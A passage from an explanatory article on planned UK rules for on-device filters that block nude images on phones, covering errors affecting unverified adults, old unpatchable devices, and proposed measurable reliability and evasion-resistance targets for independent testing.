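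Adults who don't verify their age would also be affected by the filter's errors. Apple has already done something similar on a smaller scale. According to Big Brother Watch's *Apple’s New iPhone Update Is Restricting Internet Freedom in the UK*, iOS 26.4 turned on web filtering and Communication Safety for every British user who had not verified their age. The group campaigns against such checks, but its point about the burden on unverified adults also applies to the planned law. If 5% of 50 million adults never verified their age, 2.5 million of them would have a phone that blocks some of their lawful pictures.

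Older phones complicate updates. The German article *Großbritannien plant verpflichtende Bildkontrolle auf Handys* reports that a cross-party group of MPs and peers wants filters against abuse images on every device, including phones already sold. Some of those phones will have too little memory for a robust model, and others no longer receive regular updates, so a successful attack on them could work indefinitely. ETSI requires developers to have a contingency plan for systems they can't update. For a child's old phone, the plan might be to hide all pictures sent by strangers and rely on lists of blocked sites.

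The same article points out that the proposal doesn't specify how reliable detection must be or what happens when it is wrong. Nandy told LBC that she had "run out of patience" with companies that first told her the protections for children couldn't be done. Companies can build a filter that blocks most nude pictures, but nobody has shown that a filter can block them all. Instead of demanding that, Parliament could set a minimum recall on ordinary pictures, a maximum false-positive rate, a maximum share of pictures that get through after a stated amount of effort to evade the filter, and a deadline for restoring a wrongly blocked picture. Independent testers could then check each figure on the phones children use.
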